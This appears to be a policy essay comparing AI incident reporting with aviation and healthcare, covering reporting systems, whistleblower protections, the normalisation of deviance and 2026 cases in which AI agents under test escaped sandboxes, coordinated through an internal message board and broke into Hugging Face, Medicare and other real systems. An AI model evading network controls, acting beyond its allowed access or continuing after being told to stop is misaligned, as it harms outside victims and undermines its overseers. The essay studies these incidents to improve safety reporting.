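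Medicine also lacked the statistics that aviation already had. *Incident reporting and patient safety* points out that aviation had comprehensive databases of accidents, and used reports to add warnings and detail. Health services hoped to learn from reports how often patients came to harm, but voluntary reports cannot measure this. AI is closer to medicine in this respect because it has no equivalent of aviation's count of flights and crashes. It would therefore be hard to prove that even a successful reporting system had made AI safer.

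### When aviation's own arrangements failed

Between June 2006 and March 2007, Southwest Airlines flew 46 aircraft on nearly 60,000 flights without required structural inspections. After discovering the lapse, it flew the same aircraft for another eight days, on more than 1,400 flights. Inspections later found cracks in six of the aircraft, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008). The airline said it had acted promptly and had told the FAA.

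Southwest had reported the violation to the FAA through the voluntary disclosure programme for companies. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspector had encouraged Southwest to use the programme, which would spare it any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure and proposed the $10.2 million fine only a year later. The inspector general told Congress that such joint programmes depended on "the integrity of the people using them". The Center for Public Integrity reports that several inquiries found that this integrity was often missing.

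The problem came back. A later FAA investigation found that the agency's Southwest office had accepted events that did not qualify for voluntary disclosure, including two accidents in 2019. The office had also let the airline operate 88 aircraft while knowing that required inspections were incomplete.

None of this discredits NASA's system for individuals, but it is a serious warning for AI, where the company programme is the closer precedent. A regulator that receives a company's admission of a failure and also decides whether to excuse it may come to care more about staying on good terms with the company than about getting the problem fixed.

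Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so a crew that encountered the problem could report the symptoms but not the cause.

The evening before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's log entry left out the most important symptoms, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the problem had been. A complete report of that near miss might have saved the next flight. After the crash, the software was public knowledge, but the MAX stayed in service without a permanent fix for more than four months, until a second one crashed.

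### Learning and accountability in nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for general lessons in the reporting systems of nine American industries: aviation, nuclear power, rail, dams, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, healthcare, cybersecurity and workplace safety. They compared, among other things, who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards.

Wei and Heim's most useful finding is that a reporting system can help an industry learn or hold companies responsible for harm, but systems that do both are "rare in practice". People explain their mistakes more fully to a body that cannot punish them, but holding companies responsible requires the power to punish. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that make its own supervision look poor. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

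Aviation largely works this way, and Southwest's case shows the danger of putting the confession and the penalty in the same hands.

However, compulsory reporting can serve learning as well as accountability. European law requires pilots to report and also protects those who make honest mistakes. Whether anyone can use a report to punish the person who filed it matters more than whether the report was compulsory.

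The comparison also shows why AI would probably need both kinds of system. Compulsory reporting usually covers severe harm, which is a small part of what an industry can learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent had caused major harm. Compulsory systems also lead to arguments over definitions. When American rules were vague about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that the defects existed or affected safety, though one later recalled its cars over the same faults.

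Dixon and Frase (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, based on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They propose combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, and adding an independent board to investigate serious cases.

Wei and Heim chose industries that already had well-developed reporting, and they did not weigh costs against benefits. Their comparison is therefore a good guide to how reporting systems work, but it can't show that industries with these systems are safer than those without them.

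The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's system almost exactly, with poor results. It set up a confidential programme for reporting near misses on the railways and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. NASA's neutrality was evidently not enough to persuade most railroads to join. Wei and Heim fear the same reluctance among AI developers, who compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run a joint programme.

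### Where AI differs from aviation

Hundreds of airlines fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, so a warning about a valve or runway helps many of them. Each leading AI developer, by contrast, trains its own models and keeps the details secret. If a company learns only that a rival's model escaped from a test environment, it may not know whether its own model would do the same. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share the technical information that would help others judge this.

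But many failures have causes outside the model. If a test reached a real website because of a badly configured network filter, any developer running similar tests can check its own filter the same day, without knowing anything about the model. United's warning in 1974 was about the meaning of a phrase, not the design of the aircraft. Many businesses also build on the same few AI models, much as many airlines fly the same types of aircraft. The objection remains strong for failures that come from training, because a developer may be unable to explain those without revealing how it trains its models.

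Aircraft designs also last much longer than AI models. Boeing's list of accidents in 2025 includes a 727 that was 46 years old, and a lesson about such an aircraft can stay useful for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, perhaps before anyone has finished investigating a failure, which is a good reason to send out early warnings instead of waiting for a full analysis. Reports can still be useful after a model is replaced, because developers often build the next one in much the same way and may reproduce the fault. Wei and Heim add that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix than security flaws. But a developer can update a model for all its users at once, while an airline has to repair its aircraft one by one.

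Detection is a more serious difficulty. Pilots value leniency partly because they expect the FAA to find out about a violation anyway, but the only record of a model's misbehaviour may be in the developer's own logs.

Aviation systems receive reports of events that nobody else would have noticed, so fear of discovery cannot be the only motive for reporting. Where there is little blame to fear, reporting can be nearly complete. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But few AI failures are as blameless as hitting a bird. To estimate how much a developer had left out, outsiders would need some way to check its logs, as the hospital inspectors did when they identified harm themselves and then asked who had reported it. A law could give inspectors that access.

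Finally, some reports would be dangerous to publish in full, and Suleyman's call to inform the wider world does not solve this problem. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which an industry has to share to learn, from security vulnerabilities, which are risky to share. Other industries usually handle the two through separate channels.

AI developers could do the same by sending the details of an attack only to those who can fix the weakness, and publishing a general description later. The separation would be imperfect, because one event can involve both an attack and a safety failure, and some weaknesses have no quick fix. Restricted reports would also reach fewer outside researchers who might notice a pattern.

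## Noticing a failure and raising it inside the company

The pilot who strayed into the airspace around Monterey was flying the aircraft and so noticed within about a minute. An AI agent may work for hours with nobody watching. The people responsible for it can report a failure only after they learn of it, either because somebody reads a record they kept of what the agent did or because an outsider complains.

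### Logs, alarms and complaints from outside

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that logs record the evidence an agent used for each action, any signs of uncertainty and the rule that authorised the action. If a model under test fills in a form on a real website, this record could help an engineer work out whether the model mistook the site for part of the test, and which permission let it act.

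A large developer has to rely on software to read most of its AI logs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of nine AI companies, includes survey answers from five of them. OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. A powerful reasoning model reviews each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break company rules. Another developer said it keeps all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity. If it deleted them after 30 days, it would have no records to check when a website's owner complained two months later.

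These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's covers only "standard" internal coding agents. It may not cover tests of dangerous abilities, where serious misbehaviour is most likely. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

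If a model breaks into its developer's own servers, the security team may look for an outside attacker, because companies build security alarms mainly to catch human intruders. The team running the test knows what the model was working on but may never see the alarm. Someone has to be responsible for asking whether the intruder could be the company's own model.

Engineers may also see odd behaviour and dismiss it. If an agent keeps trying to reach a blocked address, the easiest response is to treat this as a bug and restart the run. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most serious failures look so much like normal operation that organisations come to accept them before they recognise the hazard. They offer this as a perspective and do not estimate how often it happens.

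A written definition of a near miss would help. American hospital administrators said that staff had not thought most of the unreported harm needed reporting, and engineers are even less likely to report a blocked request that harmed nobody. A developer could require a report whenever an agent tries to reach a system outside its test, whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that their emergency plans include thresholds for starting a response, and OpenAI has withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. But a blocked request would presumably fall far below an emergency threshold.

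Outsiders sometimes notice failures that the developer has missed. Anthropic has a form for reporting security flaws, a programme that pays people who find them, and an email address for other safety problems, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must watch the press, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

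These channels work best for people who already know which company's model they are dealing with. The owner of a website may see only a strange form submission, with no sign that an AI system sent it. Outside experts may also be too late to catch a problem early. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety testers finished testing its latest model only after the company had put it into broad internal use. In the meantime, its own staff and monitoring tools were best placed to notice a problem.

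### The normalisation of deviance

In her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalisation of deviance" to the way organisations get used to warning signs. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they see the breach as normal.

On earlier flights, engineers had seen and openly documented hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

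Vaughan argued that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. If she is right, threatening to punish recklessness would have done little good, because none of them thought they were being reckless.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are open to the same drift. They examine *Challenger*, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and draw four mechanisms from the research on such failures:

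- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At AI companies the pressure comes from competitors and from the rivalry between the United States and China.
- Past success gives false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were good.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it. Safety researchers and product teams work separately, and a worrying test result may never reach the person who decides on the release.
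- Independent oversight weakens. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and AI developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is the closest parallel to a log that nobody reads. The reactor's operators could not treat every small anomaly as a crisis, so they had become used to handling anomalies informally, without systematically reporting or analysing them. Information that might have warned them existed within the organisation but did not reach anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on it.

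The evidence that this is happening at AI companies is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite the public departures of safety researchers, the companies' control over their own safety policies, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. They admit that the departures and the revisions of safety policies would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". They also chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them well, which meant choosing disasters. Such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. A review they cite found signs of drift in all five industries it covered, including aviation and healthcare, so drift may be common in organisations that never have a catastrophe.

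Barkett and colleagues propose telling learning from drift by checking whether companies change their safety policies in response to new safety information or loosen them in response to competition. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index offers some evidence of drift. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. But the companies changed these written policies deliberately. Vaughan described a less visible process, in which people stop noticing that they have lowered their standards.

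AI companies also have some advantages over NASA. They employ many people whose job is to worry about these risks, and some companies publish a great deal about their own failures. But an engineer can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just noise.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a no-fault reporting system modelled on NASA's. It would help most against structural secrecy, because it would carry information beyond the team that produced it. It would have helped less with *Challenger*, where the engineers had already told the people making the decision about their concerns. For cases like that, Barkett and colleagues also recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship.

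### OpenAI's staff in 2024

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI's agreements with its staff could discourage them from speaking out. Disputes arose over non-disparagement clauses, which forbid former employees to criticise the company, and over terms that could let it take back their equity. In July insiders also complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking a concern to a regulator. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators, and it published its internal reporting policy in October.

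That June, former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had called for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks, as Cointelegraph's *Former OpenAI, Anthropic employees call for ‘right to warn’ on AI risks* reported. Their open letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had resigned from OpenAI in April after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine in India in 2022 without first getting approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first but later confirmed it.

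The test in India is not known to have hurt anyone. It resembles the events a near-miss system is meant to collect, in which a safeguard fails without causing harm. Other developers might have learned from it that a partner can bypass a joint review. Instead, the public heard about it some time later, when someone who had left the company told a newspaper.

OpenAI has since changed its terms. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its confidentiality clauses may limit some public statements but not reports to regulators or within the company. It also said it uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other.

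### Legal protection for whistleblowers

American whistleblower laws leave gaps for people who report dangers from AI. Many of these dangers involve no illegal conduct, and some of the laws protect only people who have gone to the authorities. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections for people who report securities violations do not cover an employee who reports only inside the company. An engineer who tells a manager first, as most companies ask, could therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

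*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites research finding that over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. The share may be high because most employees try internal reporting first, so it does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting. But it is a good reason to get legal advice before reporting something serious, as AIWI recommends.

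California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, fills part of the gap. It forbids a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, so it does not protect everyone who might notice a failure.

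SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel inside the company for concerns of the same kind. The developer must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also give its officers and directors quarterly reports on the channel's use, and remind employees of their rights each year. Illinois's SB 315 has similar protections.

These provisions suit an engineer who believes the company is hiding a grave danger. They are less useful to one who has found a model filling in forms on a real website, because this is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk and may not violate the act. The Institute for Law and AI describes a Colorado bill with a lower threshold, which would protect employees who report a substantial risk to public safety even if the developer had complied with every law.

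US senators from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, but the bill had not become law by late January 2026.

### Companies' internal reporting policies

By mid-2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic, of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The policy it then published covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks. Anthropic says it also has a broader internal policy. Google had answered in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its policy was public, but it pointed to a general code of conduct and said that other relevant policies were internal.

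OpenAI's 13-page policy (2026), which replaced a three-page original, is the most detailed. Staff can raise an "AI safety concern" with colleagues, with the compliance team or through an anonymous line that lets the company ask follow-up questions. They can also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The company forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith.

But the compliance team handles a safety concern without a formal investigation. It consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then conclude that this was a properly made business decision, or take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. This process may be sensible when colleagues disagree about how risky a model is, but it is less suited to cases where an agent has overstepped its limits and someone needs to find out what happened.

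AIWI judged that OpenAI had addressed eight of its 13 recommendations at least partly. But the policy did not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports and annual notices that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. AIWI also doubted that the promise of no retaliation gave employees any enforceable protection beyond existing law, since most American technology companies can dismiss staff at will.

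The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy out of ten on 29 points, using published documents and survey answers. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while xAI got 1.0 and the other four 0.5 or less. Small differences mean little, because the institute gave no points where it had no information, and it gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication even though OpenAI's policy describes it. More telling, no company got any points for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking retaliation or asking people who had reported how satisfied they were.

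A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored reasonably well, yet it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination, and the timing alone does not show retaliation. The index lists no known case of retaliation at Anthropic.

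Little is known about what staff think of raising concerns inside their companies. The institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the institute reports no such result for any of the companies. The best available evidence comes from interviews with current and former employees, which campaigners for published policies describe in *Call on AI Companies*. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another thought that using it was more likely to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" than to dismissal.

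Campaigners may have heard mostly from dissatisfied people, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors interview staff and assess a company's safety culture along with its models. These auditors could ask the same questions at every developer and check whether anyone reads the logs.

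### Admitting one's own mistake

All these laws and policies mainly cover whistleblowing, in which an employee accuses a colleague, a manager or the company of wrongdoing and needs a promise that the company will not punish the accusation. In no-blame reporting, people report their own mistakes, so an engineer who has misconfigured a test needs a promise that the company will not punish the mistake itself.

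OpenAI's policy forbids adverse action against someone because they raised a concern. If an engineer reports their own error, OpenAI may not punish them for reporting it, but nothing in the policy stops a manager from holding the error itself against them. The policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so the engineer could still get a bad performance review.

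The policy comes close to just culture in one respect. Its definition of misconduct includes "intentional violations of AI policies", which suggests that accidental violations are less serious. But its examples of misconduct also include mishandling restricted data and bypassing access controls, with no mention of intent. An engineer who caused an incident by accident could not be sure of being safe from a misconduct finding.

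The Future of Life Institute gives five companies full marks for protecting "honest mistakes", by which it means concerns that employees report in good faith but that turn out to be wrong. None of its 29 points covers whether a company protects people who report their own errors at work.

No AI developer is publicly known to promise staff that it won't punish them for failures they report, though some may follow this practice informally. Software engineers, including Google's, have long held "blameless" reviews after a service breaks down, and the same habit may carry over to teams that test models. But an informal habit depends on the manager, and new staff cannot know in advance how theirs will react. American airlines address this with written agreements that limit how the employer can use a report against the person who sent it. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule without waiting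 for a new law.

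## Telling the victims and the public

When an engineer admits to their company that they misconfigured a test, the company must decide whether to tell the people whose systems the model reached, and whether to publish anything. Most of the evidence about how AI developers make these decisions comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models under test had entered other organisations' computers.

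### Experiments, product faults and accidents

Many of the alarming stories that AI developers publish about their own models describe experiments, in which researchers invent a situation that might tempt a model to misbehave and record what it does. Anthropic has described models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported another Anthropic experiment, in which the company's model Claude raised the alarm about a failed safety test and carried on after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Developers publish many such results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

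These experiments can expose a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone. But the researchers choose the situation, so the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, or how well the company copes when it does. Publishing them is also fairly painless, since there is no victim to apologise to and the researchers planned to publish from the start. They are like a simulator session in which the instructor simulates an engine failure, which airlines learn a lot from but don't consider an incident.

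Developers also publish accounts of faults in their products. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) consists of five updates posted in under two hours on 23 February 2026. It gives the time of each step but does not include the cause. OpenAI published a much fuller account in 2025 after it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. It explained how its tests had missed the problem and admitted that some testers had felt something was off. Other developers could learn from this post-mortem. But customers notice a broken or fawning chatbot for themselves, so a company gains little by keeping quiet about it.

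Aviation reports mostly describe events that nobody planned and that outsiders might never have discovered. The AI equivalent is a report of a model doing something its developer did not intend, outside an experiment designed to provoke that behavior. An event that starts as a test can still qualify. If researchers ask a model to attack a pretend company and it attacks a real one, the attack on the real company is an accident rather than a test result.

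A reader can't reliably tell which of these they are looking at from the type of document. Anthropic has disclosed failures in a risk report, a document meant to assess dangers in general. One of them came to light through an outside tip in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work, and the opening had existed for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The same month, the company disclosed that an internal copy of its Mythos model had gained access it should not have had. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that a researcher found out when the model emailed them during lunch in a park.

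### OpenAI's missed warnings

The best-documented accident of this kind began about two months before it had a victim. In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It intended the agents running on these models to work separately, and had denied many of them internet access. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left a note on a shared internal system asking if anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began using the system as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission.

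Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. This was already an incident, even though nobody outside had yet complained, because the models had gone beyond the limits their operator had set. In the same month, agents also used other people's accounts on Hugging Face, the company whose systems they later entered. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting that activity to the later break-in.

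On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents used the shared system so heavily that it crashed, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

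OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not understand the importance of the message board, even though colleagues had seen it in May and June. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. One group knew that models were communicating and getting out, while another knew that a server had failed and treated the matter as a server problem.

On 6 July, the day after it found the compromise, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams routinely report flaws privately to whoever can fix them, but they had no such routine for telling anyone that a model had gone looking for one. Other developers running powerful agents in similar tests got no warning.

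Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. That seems right. The on-call decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had worked out what was happening by then. That decision would also have been an excellent subject for a near-miss report.

### Hugging Face goes first

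Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was behind it.

Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered the system. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and apologised for the disruption.

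The notice also recommended that other companies have an AI model they can run on their own machines ready before they need it. This lesson had little to do with Hugging Face's own mistakes. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff switched to a model they could run themselves. Aviation bulletins contain a lot of advice like this, specific enough to use the next day. Hugging Face published the notice within about a week of the attack, before it had finished investigating.

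OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had obtained OpenAI's data.

Two days later another alarm went off at OpenAI, and this time the staff began shutting the tests down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. They contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

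OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, counting from the alarm of 19 July. It told the victim after one day and everyone else after two. But by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack, called the police and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. It would very likely have identified OpenAI before long. We can therefore learn little from this case about what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

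### The first notice and its critics

OpenAI (2026) published its notice under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face "to address security incident during model evaluation". The text was more candid than the headline. In it, OpenAI admitted that its models had driven the attack and called the event unprecedented. OpenAI also said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alarm on 19 July, but it left out the earlier alarms and what staff had seen in May. It may not yet have connected them.

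Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that OpenAI's notice "was very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." The notice gives this view some support, since it moves from the break-in to how capable OpenAI's models have become at cybersecurity, and invites defenders to apply for access to them. But other companies needed to know that models could now carry out such a break-in, and OpenAI could hardly warn them without describing what its own models could do.

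Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail about how the models had behaved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying that the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences.

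An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the event felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI had disclosed one of them the day before its Hugging Face notice, saying it had shut down another internal model that got out of its test environment. If there were others, they are the kind of incident that a near-miss reporting system is meant to collect. Booth also notes that no law required OpenAI to disclose even the Hugging Face attack.

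Late in July, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI had contributed and which Fortune (2026) compared to a science-fiction novel. On 28 July, OpenAI updated its own notice to correct the impression that one of the models was awaiting release. It said the model was a research prototype that it would never have released to the public. It also said that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services.

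### The August report

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first notice. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, published the results of their own investigation the same day.

Much of what is known about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from its own report, including the decision not to stop the test in June. A company trying only to protect itself would have left that out. OpenAI admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not used this monitoring where the danger was greatest. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the models' alignment had failed as much as its security had.

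Some of the findings would be useful to any developer. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When agents could not do a task and had no acceptable way to give up, they tried increasingly risky things. Many already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring required more. A rival can check its own tests for impossible tasks without knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

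The report explains at length why the agents behaved as they did, and quotes their reasoning. But it hardly explains why the team that saw them on the internet in May didn't get the message to the incident responders, or what the on-call staff knew when they let the test continue. OpenAI says it is reviewing these matters separately. The investigators of the TWA crash asked similar questions about the crew, and other developers could learn as much from the answers here as from the agents' reasoning.

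The same day, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's first notice was thin, but within two days it had prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found signs of a problem that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three cases, the oldest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

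Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, the models were in fact connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems while trying to attack an imaginary target. At one organisation, a model got into a working database that held several hundred rows of data. In another case, a model's actions affected 15 real systems, including those of a security firm it had not set out to attack.

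The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on. Another suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic presents this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models, but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

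Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the cases, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI developer will disclose a failure that nobody else would have found. Unlike Hugging Face, these victims had not caught their intruder, and Anthropic could have fixed the connection and said nothing. Disclosure was probably less embarrassing than usual that week, because OpenAI had just attracted the world's attention with a worse event, and Anthropic used part of its post to list how its own case differed from OpenAI's. Even so, Anthropic had gone looking for problems and disclosed what it found.

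It is also the clearest case in AI of a lesson reaching a rival, which United's warning did not do in 1974. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have started its search two months sooner. At least one of Anthropic's three intrusions had happened by then, but the victim would have heard about it earlier.

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". That is generous to a supplier, but it isn't a promise to the staff who set up the tests, and Anthropic has not publicly said how it treated them.

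### More cases come to light

Anthropic was in a hurry to publish and relied on an AI agent for the first search of its records, which missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported all this on 9 September.

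In July, Anthropic had described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Its follow-up at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, treated alignment as part of the problem too. The follow-up also disclosed, in very little detail, near misses in which models had taken advantage of badly configured test environments without harming any outside system.

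In a fifth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later. The institute disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own test before Anthropic published an analysis, which is roughly what everyone involved is expected to do in aviation.

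### Australia's Medicare statistics

While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that another model had broken into an Australian government website. The model was working as an internal agent, with the task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from one agency, then entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

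Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the event internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for the public's tips about security flaws, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

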